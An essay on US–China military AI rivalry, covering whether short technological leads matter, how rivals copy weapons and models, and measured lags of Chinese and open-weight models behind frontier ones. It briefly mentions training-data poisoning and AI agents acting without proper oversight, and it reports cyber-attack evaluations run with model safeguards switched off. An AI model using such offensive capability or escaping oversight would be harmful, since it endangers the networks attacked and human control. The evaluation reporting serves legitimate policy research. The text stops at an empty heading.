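# Military AI arms races: temporary technological leads and the case for defensive mitigation

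## The argument and the rivalry it concerns

A military AI arms race, in the loose sense, is a competition between states to deploy artificial intelligence (AI) for military use before their rivals do. The United States and China are the main competitors. Both want AI that finds targets, coordinates drones and helps commanders decide faster, and each measures its forces against the other's.

Critics doubt that such a race is worth running. One line of reasoning has four premises:

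1. What one side can build, its rivals can usually soon have.
2. A short lead seldom turns into a lasting gain.
3. Mitigation, meaning measures that make a country harder to hurt, keeps its value after the rival catches up.
4. Racing uses up resources and caution that mitigation needs.

The conclusion is that, at the margin, mitigation deserves priority.

Because the conclusion applies "at the margin", it concerns only where the next billion dollars or the next team of engineers should go, and a state could accept it and still build weapons. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new weapon gives its owner an edge for six months, until the rival copies it, and that repairs to the power grid, at the same cost, keep attackers out for ten years. The repairs last twenty times as long, so they are the better purchase even if a month of protection is worth only a tenth as much as a month of the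 edge. The answer may change if the rival needs ten years to copy the weapon (against premise 1), if the owner can win something in six months and keep it afterwards (against premise 2), or if attackers find a way around the repairs within weeks (against premise 3). If the state can comfortably do both, it doesn't have to choose between them (against premise 4).

### Basic terms

A *lead* (for the rival, a *lag*) is the time between one side getting a usable capability and its rival getting an equivalent one. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) give a commercial example in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. The American company OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering), in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

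*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others by any means, including theft. For example, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. o1 was one in late 2024 but no longer is. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. Meta's Llama is an example, and DeepSeek built some versions of R1 on it.

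*Defensive mitigation* covers measures that reduce the harm a capability can do, whoever holds it. When a water company repairs a flaw in its control software, it stops both local criminals and foreign intelligence services from using that flaw. *Resilience* is the part of mitigation that lets a society or military force keep working, or recover, after an attack succeeds. The water company has some resilience if its staff can run the pumps by hand while the computers are down.

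### The rivalry in late 2026

The Trump administration compares the AI contest to the space race and names global dominance as its goal in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the title "Winning the Race". The proposed measures include lighter regulation, faster permits for data centers and stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips. The administration also wants the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively and have priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency.

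Much of the plan is still mitigation. It provides for a center where operators of critical infrastructure can share warnings about AI threats, teams that respond when AI systems fail, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and government tests of whether frontier models are useful for cyberattacks or for making weapons of mass destruction. Its reason for the tests is close to premise 1. Because America leads, the risks in American frontier models are probably a preview of what adversaries will have "in the near future". The same officials encourage American companies to release open-weight models, which rivals can download as easily as allies can. So the people who want to win the race seem to expect parts of the lead to be short, and they already pay for some mitigation. They disagree with the critics largely about the balance between racing and mitigation.

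The Pentagon's own strategy puts more weight on speed. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, declared military AI a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the forces get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He launched seven "pace-setting projects", including Swarm Forge, in which elite units test ways of fighting with and against AI, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for managing battles. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

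Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which bears directly on premise 4. He did not define alignment, but Arbel and Tokson take him to mean the fit between what AI systems do and what humans want from them, which is the usual sense. He also listed testing and evaluation, along with contracting and hiring, among the areas where the department must clear away "blockers". The memorandum shows that the department wants its officers to favor speed when it conflicts with caution, though it does not prove that anyone has skipped a test.

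Beijing uses drier public language in its plan for 2026–2030, adopted in March 2026. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government undertakes to "fast-track" unmanned and intelligent combat forces and capabilities to counter them. It also wants China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to adopt civilian technology faster. Tang points out in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that unmanned and intelligent warfare is new to the five-year plans of the Xi Jinping era, while the goal of adopting civilian technology keeps returning because earlier reforms fell short. Like the White House, the Chinese planners also call for mitigation. They want to prepare for worst cases, make the economy and society more resilient, and better protect important targets.

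Purchasing documents show what the PLA wants in more detail. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and read a large subset of them by hand. In many of the requests, the PLA sought ways to counter particular American strengths. It asked for tools to detect US ships and submarines and for technology to counteract US satellites. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. The collection excludes classified requests and contains no major weapons systems, and what the PLA requests may be far from what it has.

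China's longer-term aim is to match or exceed the US military by mid-century, according to Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. They reviewed more than 100 articles from journals and newspapers tied to the PLA and found that many of its decision-makers are starting to see that AI may create new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. According to the Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The department also judged in that report that Beijing has been catching up in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025).

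### Is it an arms race?

Hegseth used the phrase "AI arms race" in his memorandum. Five years earlier, the American defense analyst Paul Scharre had argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) that no such race existed. He used a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which an arms race is abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, caused by their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Scharre compared these rates with a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Doubling that amount in one year would have raised total defense spending by less than 1 percent. Private investment was far larger,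 but Scharre excluded it because most of it had nothing to do with weapons.

That last step is weaker now because Hegseth's strategy is to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into American AI. A rule that commercial models must reach the troops within 30 days means that the military benefits almost directly from civilian spending. The Chinese plan has the same purpose. Even so, companies build data centers mainly to sell services, and Wallace's definition requires military rivalry to be the cause. The announced Chinese budgets don't pass his threshold either. The Department of War reports that China's defense budget has nearly doubled since 2013, Xi's first full year in office, which is about 6 percent a year before inflation. Hegseth's memorandum gives no total for the department's own AI spending. On the available evidence, this is still not an "arms race"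 in the strict sense, although "race" fairly describes how both militaries are now hurrying.

Scharre preferred to call the situation a *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. In December 2025, for example, the Department of War assured Congress that the United States does not seek to dominate China. A few weeks later, it published a strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". A prudent planner in Beijing would believe the second statement over the first.

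Scharre objected to the word but still considered the competition dangerous. He feared that the mere belief in a race would lead militaries to field AI systems before testing them properly. His precedent was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. During its development, the Pentagon ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and government auditors blamed "schedule pressures". The same condition later brought down a V-22 in April 2000, killing 19 service members. This is good evidence that hurry reduces testing, which is half of premise 4. But the program manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor, so the case does not show how much a rivalry adds to the ordinary pressures of a large program.

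### Two modern statements of the argument

*Technology Roulette* (2018), a report by former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that superiority is not the same as security. Drawing on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems, Danzig expects militaries to lose control of some of what they create when the technology is complex, opaque and new. He expects some of these losses to be accidents and others to be emergent effects, which are behaviors that nobody designed and that arise when systems interact. The "flash crashes" that Scharre describes in financial markets, where automated trading at superhuman speed helps cause sudden price swings, are a civilian example. Sabotage is another danger, for instance when an enemy plants false data in an AI system's training data.

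Diffusion makes these risks worse. Danzig holds that proliferation almost always follows closely on innovation, so a dangerous technology soon reaches militaries with lower safety standards and less money for safety. An escaped pathogen or computer virus can then do harm far from the country that made it. Deterrence does not prevent such accidents, because the threat of retaliation discourages only deliberate attacks. "Error is as important as malevolence," he told Breaking Defense (2018). He has little faith in the usual remedy of keeping a human "in the loop" of each decision.

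Danzig therefore wants the military to move some of its effort from preparing for attacks to planning for accidents, and to design systems that fail gently and recover. He also wants the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own systems through shared reporting, common contingency plans and treaties. He accepts that superiority strengthens deterrence and does not ask the United States to give it up. His report supports shifting effort toward mitigation, but it can't establish how much to shift because, as he concedes, nobody can reliably estimate the risks he describes.

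Arbel and Tokson, writing in May 2026, attack the idea of the race more directly. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but they see no finish line in military AI, only a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities. To win permanently, a state would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. Otherwise, they expect a lead to bring only small, temporary rewards, because knowledge of AI leaks quickly. They also argue that a leader who speeds up makes the follower speed up too. OpenAI kept its methods secret, yet the release of o1 showed every competitor that the approach worked and was worth funding. Racing also rewards shortcuts and tempts officials to hand decisions to AI agents without proper oversight.

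The claim about pulling the follower along is the boldest of these, and it is partly at odds with Arbel and Tokson's own account. They also write that o1 shifted the competition to an area where Chinese labs could innovate for themselves. To the extent that those labs can, American restraint would slow them less. Arbel and Tokson also concede that a lead is worth having, and that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit regulation, measured pacing and international agreements. They thus support premises 1, 2 and 4, but say little about whether mitigation keeps its value, a question on which Danzig is a better source.

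### The case for racing

Defenders of racing can grant that any single advance spreads and still want to be first. Hegseth's memorandum describes American forces updating their systems "faster than the enemy can adapt", so that a new lead begins as the old one runs out. It also cites assets that a rival cannot simply copy, such as two decades of data from combat operations. History offers some support. Scharre, who is critical of the arms-race label, recalls that output per head in Britain and Germany more than doubled between 1830 and 1890, while in Russia, which industrialized late, it rose by 7 percent. By 1914, he adds, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. (He applies the lesson mainly to the civilian economy, where he expects AI's larger long-run benefits.) Even a brief lead could deter an attack if it came in the right year, and the Pentagon's 2027 date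 for Taiwan makes that a practical concern. Being ahead may also help with mitigation, since a country that builds the most capable models sees the dangers before its enemies can use them. And if AI ever gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, superiority so large that it could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones, a lead of a few months might be enough to win.

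## How a rival comes to have the same technology, and when it cannot

As premise 1 expects, rivals catch up, and they do so by several routes that differ in speed and in how much of the technology they provide. A spy may copy a blueprint in an afternoon, but the engineers who receive it may need twenty years to build the machine.

### The routes

A rival can sometimes develop the same technology without getting anything from the leader. Scientists in different countries read the same journals and work on the same problems, so they often reach the same idea at about the same time. Britain and Germany, for example, each invented radar-confusing foil in the Second World War. Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with an all-big-gun main armament, in 1906. Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, points out in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* that Japan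 and the United States had the idea first but built their ships more slowly.

A rival can also learn a lot from seeing that something works. Researchers spend much of their effort on ideas that fail, so once one team has succeeded, others can put their money into the same idea with far less risk. The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls this "vicarious knowledge" in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* (2020). *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, compares it to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one man had done it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had made little information public.

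Spies and hackers can supply details that outsiders cannot observe, as Soviet spies did with the atomic bomb. But a rival must also be able to build what the stolen plans describe. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) explains how a spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn to make the quiet propellers used on American submarines. Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them, so in the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought better machines from a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export rules.

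Capturing or buying a finished weapon and taking it apart has similar limits. China obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. It also bought a Russian Su-33 fighter from Ukraine and copied it as the carrier-based J-15. According to Gilli and Gilli, the J-15's engine is so weak that the plane can take off from a carrier's ramp only with half its fuel or with four missiles.

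Buying technology openly can work better, because the seller often helps. In 1905, Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-made warships. Japan bought foreign examples, tested them thoroughly and improved on them, and by 1913 it had two battleships faster and larger than their British counterparts. Farley suspects that this kind of legal trade, which now often includes joint production, spreads military technology more effectively than hacking. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023) gives a possible example: China has had trouble making its nuclear submarines quiet, and Russian help could determine how fast it catches up. Ordinary commercial products can reach both sides with almost no delay, since both can order the same camera or subscribe to the same software.

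Finally, knowledge spreads through publications and people. The Ford Motor Company let writers publish its manufacturing methods in full, and other industries soon adopted mass production. China has recruited former engineers from Western aerospace companies. How much knowledge one recruit can pass on depends on the technology. In the early 20th century, one person could know how to design and build a whole machine. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, so any one of them knows only a small part of it.

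### The same routes in AI

All of these routes are open in AI, and some are unusually fast. Once Google published the transformer, any laboratory with enough computers could build one.

Competitors learned little more from OpenAI's o1 than that its approach worked, but this confirmed researchers' long-standing speculation that a model might gain new abilities if it did more computing before it answered. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, though its figure for o1 is largely guesswork. Arbel and Tokson treat R1 as a response to o1. The dates fit that reading, but they would also fit if DeepSeek had already been working on the idea, in which case R1 would be partly an independent invention.

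*Distillation* means training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The copier sends the stronger model many questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The copier does not need access to the stronger model's parameters. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this. By Anthropic's account, which Arbel and Tokson cite, the three companies held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could also reach, so such copying is probably hard to spot.

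Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability, but not all of it. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 97.3 percent on MATH, a test of mathematics problems, and a smaller model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, the same small model 33.8 percent, and one with 32 billion parameters 62.1 percent. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company come close to the frontier with several times less computing power. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill, which matters for military use because an army that wants help reading satellite images does not need a model that is also good at law and poetry.

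The leader can limit distillation by keeping its best models to itself or to selected customers, but it gives up that option when it releases a model's weights (its parameters). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) contrasts weights, which people can copy around the world and the developer can hardly recall, with drones, which need factories, operators and maintenance. Open releases help leaders as well as followers. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

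Anyone who stole the weights of an unreleased model would get the same benefit. Arbel and Tokson consider AI models easier to steal than nuclear secrets because private companies keep the models in networked data centers. They mention at least one known breach in which intruders took proprietary data from a major AI company, but they report no theft of a frontier model.

Even so, a follower can copy constantly and never catch up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, combined. Epoch AI points out that even if these two companies understood a new American method on the day it appeared, they would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the Americans would keep working meanwhile. The Americans can also copy Chinese ideas. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference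 in computing power, though it does not rule this out. If Epoch AI is right, premise 1 may be true of each American advance while the United States still stays ahead overall, much as defenders of racing expect.

### Why commercial technology spreads quickly

In an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz explains why AI should spread by comparing it to electricity and the combustion engine. These are *general-purpose technologies*, which have uses throughout the economy, so companies in many countries want to develop them, sell them and copy one another's improvements. This weakens any *first-mover advantage*, a benefit that only the first to have a capability gets. Railways, for instance, let 19th-century armies gather and move troops faster. But merchants wanted them too, so dense networks grew up around the world,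 and it was hard for any country to keep an advantage in them. By contrast, a technology with only military uses interests fewer people, and governments try to keep it secret.

Horowitz expects only some military AI to spread as railways did. He thinks rivals will fairly quickly match systems like Project Maven, an American military program that analyzes drone video, because it depends on image recognition much like the software that tags vacation photos. Software that manages a whole battle has no obvious civilian counterpart, so militaries would have to do more of the research themselves, in secret, and the first to succeed could stay ahead for longer. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) makes a similar distinction between uses that build directly on open civilian research and complex weapon systems that contain AI.

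So far, both militaries have relied heavily on commercial AI. Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models depends on it, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found in 2023 that China had made rapid progress in military AI by using commercial advances. General models have also made Horowitz's distinction somewhat less clear, because an officer can use the same commercial model to summarize reports and to help plan an attack. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that AI capabilities spread "like wildfire" because AI is dual-use software, with both civilian and military uses. This is plausible for the software, but less so for the aircraft, ships and missiles it is meant to guide.

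### The case that copying has become harder

Gilli and Gilli asked why American weapons remained largely unrivaled almost thirty years after the Cold War. World trade had grown enormously, and in 2007, 2009 and 2011 Chinese hackers had taken about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of stealth fighters. They reasoned that if copying were easy, China should have caught up.

"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" argues that modern weapons are hard to copy because they are so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The parts have to work together, and the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of parts. If any part could interfere with any other, 300 parts would allow about 45,000 conflicts between pairs, and 300,000 parts would allow about 45 billion. Software adds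 to the complexity. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Designers have very little room for error, since three screws sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft easier to detect by radar.

According to Gilli and Gilli, copying saves time and money only if the imitator has the laboratories, machines and skilled workers to use what it learns, which they call *absorptive capacity*. A century ago, ordinary industry supplied most of this capacity. Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, was producing a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Today's weapons need specialized equipment, such as supersonic wind tunnels, and shipyard workers take six to eight years to approach full productivity.

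A rival must also acquire the know-how, but much of it is now *tacit*, meaning that people learn it by doing and cannot fully write it down. Even the original maker can lose it. The United States took ten years and spent more than $90 million to reproduce a nuclear warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that it had made in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and nearly all the experts had left.

Gilli and Gilli test their theory on two cases. The first is Germany's response to the Dreadnought, a ship so powerful that it made all existing battleships obsolete. Germany caught up within three to five years, even though it had little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval program, had discouraged research on turbines, the new type of engine that made the Dreadnought fast, but by 1911 German companies were making turbines as good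 as British ones. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45 percent of British shells.

The second case is China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China could learn from stolen designs, Russian engineers and foreign aerospace companies on its soil, and its economy was growing fast. It began work in the late 1990s and commissioned its J-20 in 2017. The Americans had also needed about twenty years, so copying saved China no time. It also saved little money. By one estimate, a J-20 cost $100 million to $120 million, compared with about $143 million for an F-22. Gilli and Gilli still judged the J-20 inferior, partly because its sides and rear were easier to detect. The engines were the worst problem. China spent some $22 billion developing combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015,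 but one meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers reportedly still did not know why.

Farley objected that comparing the Dreadnought to stealth aircraft is unfair, because the Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technology while stealth required new research. He suggested precision-guided weapons, which China has mastered more successfully, as a better modern parallel. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that some of the Dreadnought's components were barely out of development, and that the F-22 also improved on earlier aircraft. They also argued that the growth in complexity over 150 years matters more than the type of innovation. This is a fair defense of the comparison, but it doesn't address Farley's other point, that many important weapons are much simpler than a stealth fighter. He thinks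 the spread of cruise missiles, and even of nuclear weapons, depends largely on whether governments choose to build them.

Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh debated the Gillis in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019), an exchange of letters in the journal *International Security*. In his earlier article, Horowitz had already accepted that complexity and secret components make advanced weapons hard to copy. But he called stealth "an outlier", uniquely difficult to copy among the military technologies of the past few hundred years. The Gillis instead see stealth as an example of where weapons in general are heading. They expect AI to make weapons even more complex, and therefore harder to copy.

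Experience with drones has since given Horowitz's side some support. In March 2019, Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Why China Can’t Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", because drones were vulnerable, hard to build well and dependent on communications that most countries lacked. He meant the drones of that time. But a weapon does not have to be complex to matter. In Ukraine, both sides later adopted cheap drones in great numbers, and the early advantage wore off.

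The Gillis' evidence on the J-20 also ends in early 2019, so it shows that the American lead in stealth fighters lasted well over a decade, but not that it still exists. More recent analysis supports their emphasis on skill. According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), Major Derek Ecklebe of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute considers stealth technology "only part of the equation" and thinks the United States gains its advantage by combining it with tactics and other forces. But China has invested heavily in air defenses against stealth aircraft, so the advantage may shrink even if China never builds a fighter equal to the F-22.

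### Where the advantage lies

Chipmaking provides another lasting lead. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print tiny circuits on silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, spent many years developing the machines. Arbel and Tokson attribute the decades-long leads in EUV and stealth to industrial capacity, huge investment and tacit manufacturing skill. "Decades" overstates the lead in EUV, because chipmakers began mass production with it only around 2019, but the Gillis found the same cause in fighter aircraft.

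The cases suggest that a rival can usually match an advantage soon if it lies in ideas or files, but will probably need years if it lies in factories, tacit skill or organization. Most military AI systems involve some of each.

A trained model's weights are a file, so a rival that steals or downloads a copy gets the model's full capability without paying for the training. The rival still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than its maker needed to train it. It gets only that version, so unless it can train models itself, its copy will be out of date when the next one appears.

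Training methods are mostly ideas, and the history of o1 suggests that they spread within months. But some of the skill is tacit, because researchers learn from experience which experiments are worth running and why a training run goes wrong. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, according to Epoch AI, so learning from others has not removed their need to experiment.

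Advanced chips are hard for a rival to copy, because very few companies can make them. But Chinese companies can still buy them, smuggle them or rent computing power abroad, and American export controls are meant to stop this. The lead in manufacturing may therefore last many years, while the lead in available computing power may be shorter and depends on how well officials enforce the controls.

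Fielded weapons combine all of these. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone that a pilot flies remotely. A version that flew itself would look the same from outside but run different software. A rival that already had a similar drone might close the gap by copying a file. A rival without one would first have to build the aircraft, sensors and communication links, and then protect the whole system against jamming and hacking.

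A rival doesn't have an equivalent weapon until it has every ingredient, so the lead lasts until the rival acquires the slowest one. Premise 1 is therefore strongest for capabilities that are almost entirely software, such as tools for finding flaws in other people's programs, and weakest for complex aircraft and submarines, where AI is one of thousands of components.

### Having a technology and using it

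A country may also have every ingredient of a technology and still gain little from it. According to Horowitz's *adoption-capacity theory*, the spread of a military innovation and its effect on the balance of power depend on how much money and organizational change it requires. Money is the simpler requirement. Organizational change is harder when the innovation alters what a military sees as its main job or threatens the status of powerful groups such as fighter pilots.

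Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918. The British were the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so they used the carrier's planes mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships. They saw that a carrier could be a moving airfield whose planes attacked on their own, and they overtook Britain. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. In 1940, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. Horowitz attributes Germany's large advantage in the Battle of France to blitzkrieg, its new way of using them together.

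Some AI systems require more change than others. Software that sorts drone video helps analysts do their existing job faster, and no senior officer loses status because of it. Replacing crewed fighters with swarms of cheap drones would disrupt careers, training and budgets. Horowitz suspects that resistance to this kind of change contributed to the US military's decision not to fund a combat drone based on the X-47B, an experimental aircraft that could take off from and land on carriers by itself. The Navy chose a drone that refuels crewed aircraft instead.

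*Engines of Power* (2021) adds that a military needs a wide base of engineers who can adapt general AI models to many specific tasks, and that this matters more than having a few star researchers. It predicts that AI's largest military effects will come only after a long period of preparation. That forecast predates today's models and may overestimate the time needed. Militaries still need to change how they are organized, though, and Hegseth's 30-day rule meets only part of that need, because a unit can receive a new model within a month and still plan, train and promote people as it did before.

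The strength of the argument against racing therefore depends partly on how well the leader reorganizes. A leader that reorganizes well may keep its advantage long after its rival has the same software. A leader that reorganizes slowly may gain little before the rival gets the technology, and the rival may then make better use of it. Countries can also share experience of how to use a weapon. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons from the battlefield and develop systems together. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so Russia's experience in Ukraine may be especially useful to it, although Chinese units would still have to practice what the Russians learned.

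## How long leads in AI have lasted

Researchers can measure the lag between AI models more directly than that between fighter engines, because anyone with access to two models can give them the same tests. Since 2023, the best Chinese models have usually trailed the best American ones by several months. Chinese models have never overtaken American ones on Epoch AI's index of general ability.

### How researchers compute a lag

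The first step is to put many models on one scale. A single test won't do, because strong models all get full marks on an easy one and weak models all fail a hard one. Researchers therefore combine many tests, using a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, uses the simplest version. CAISI (2026) assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability *p* of the model solving the task is

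*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and 73 percent of the time on a task one unit easier. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Epoch AI builds its index in a similar way.

The second step is to find when the leader first reached the follower's score. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 151.60. The best American models scored about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.45. K2.6 therefore arrived 153 days, or about five months, after an American model first passed its score.

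This calculation depends partly on judgment because new models arrive in jumps. Counting from the August 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.00 and which K2.6 narrowly beat, gives a gap of more than eight months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and the much stronger GPT-5.5. Epoch AI normally counts a follower as having caught up unless the older model is better by a statistically significant margin. If it required the follower to have the higher score, its estimate of the average lag for open-weight models in early 2026 would rise from four months to six.

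All of these are *backward-looking* lags, which measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. A planner would rather know the *forward-looking* lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, but nobody can measure that until the follower gets there. The two can differ a lot after a big advance. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, published in July 2026, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 put Moonshot's new Kimi K3 about five months behind on Epoch AI's scale. But by extending the trend lines, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would need eleven months to match Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model that Anthropic had announced in April.

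### The measurements

Several groups have published estimates of how far some AI models lag behind others, using different models and tests. Epoch AI has compared Chinese with American models day by day since 2023. It also compared open-weight models with closed models (those available only through the developer's own service) in early 2026. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in five fields, including mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

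Other studies have looked only at cyber skills, which are the closest thing to a military capability in the public tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks for the models to attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later cyber estimate, based on its own index of about fifteen sets of tests. Most of these require a model to write an *exploit*, code that uses a software flaw to break in. Lyptus Research ran 291 offensive hacking tasks, according to The Decoder.

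| Measured by | Period | Follower | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Chinese models, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 months |
| AISI | 2025 | Open-weight models, cyber | 6 to 10 months |
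| AISI | mid-2026 | Open-weight models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The longest lag in Epoch AI's series on Chinese models was 14 months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the Chinese and open-weight figures largely describe the same models, though before mid-2024 American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama were ahead of the Chinese ones.

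These figures support premise 1 fairly well. If a rival can match almost any new model within a year, the leader has little time to exploit it. But the lag has persisted, as defenders of racing would expect, because the Americans usually had a better model by the time a Chinese model caught up with the previous one.

It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The British institute found that the lag in cyber skills had shrunk by mid-2026, but warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that April. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of the British range, but the two estimates are based on different tests, so this does not prove that the lag has grown again.

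### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together soon after its release on 16 July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a more concrete picture of how far the model was behind the best American ones. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps in sequence, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier.

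Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3 had caught up if having a capability means succeeding at least once, but not if it means succeeding more often than not, which is closer to what a military would need. In a second test, the institutes gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious result, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

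The institutes call these results preliminary. They ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 and switched off the safeguards of the American models to measure their full ability. The simulated network also had no defenders, so an attack that works there might fail against a well-protected company.

### The newest figures

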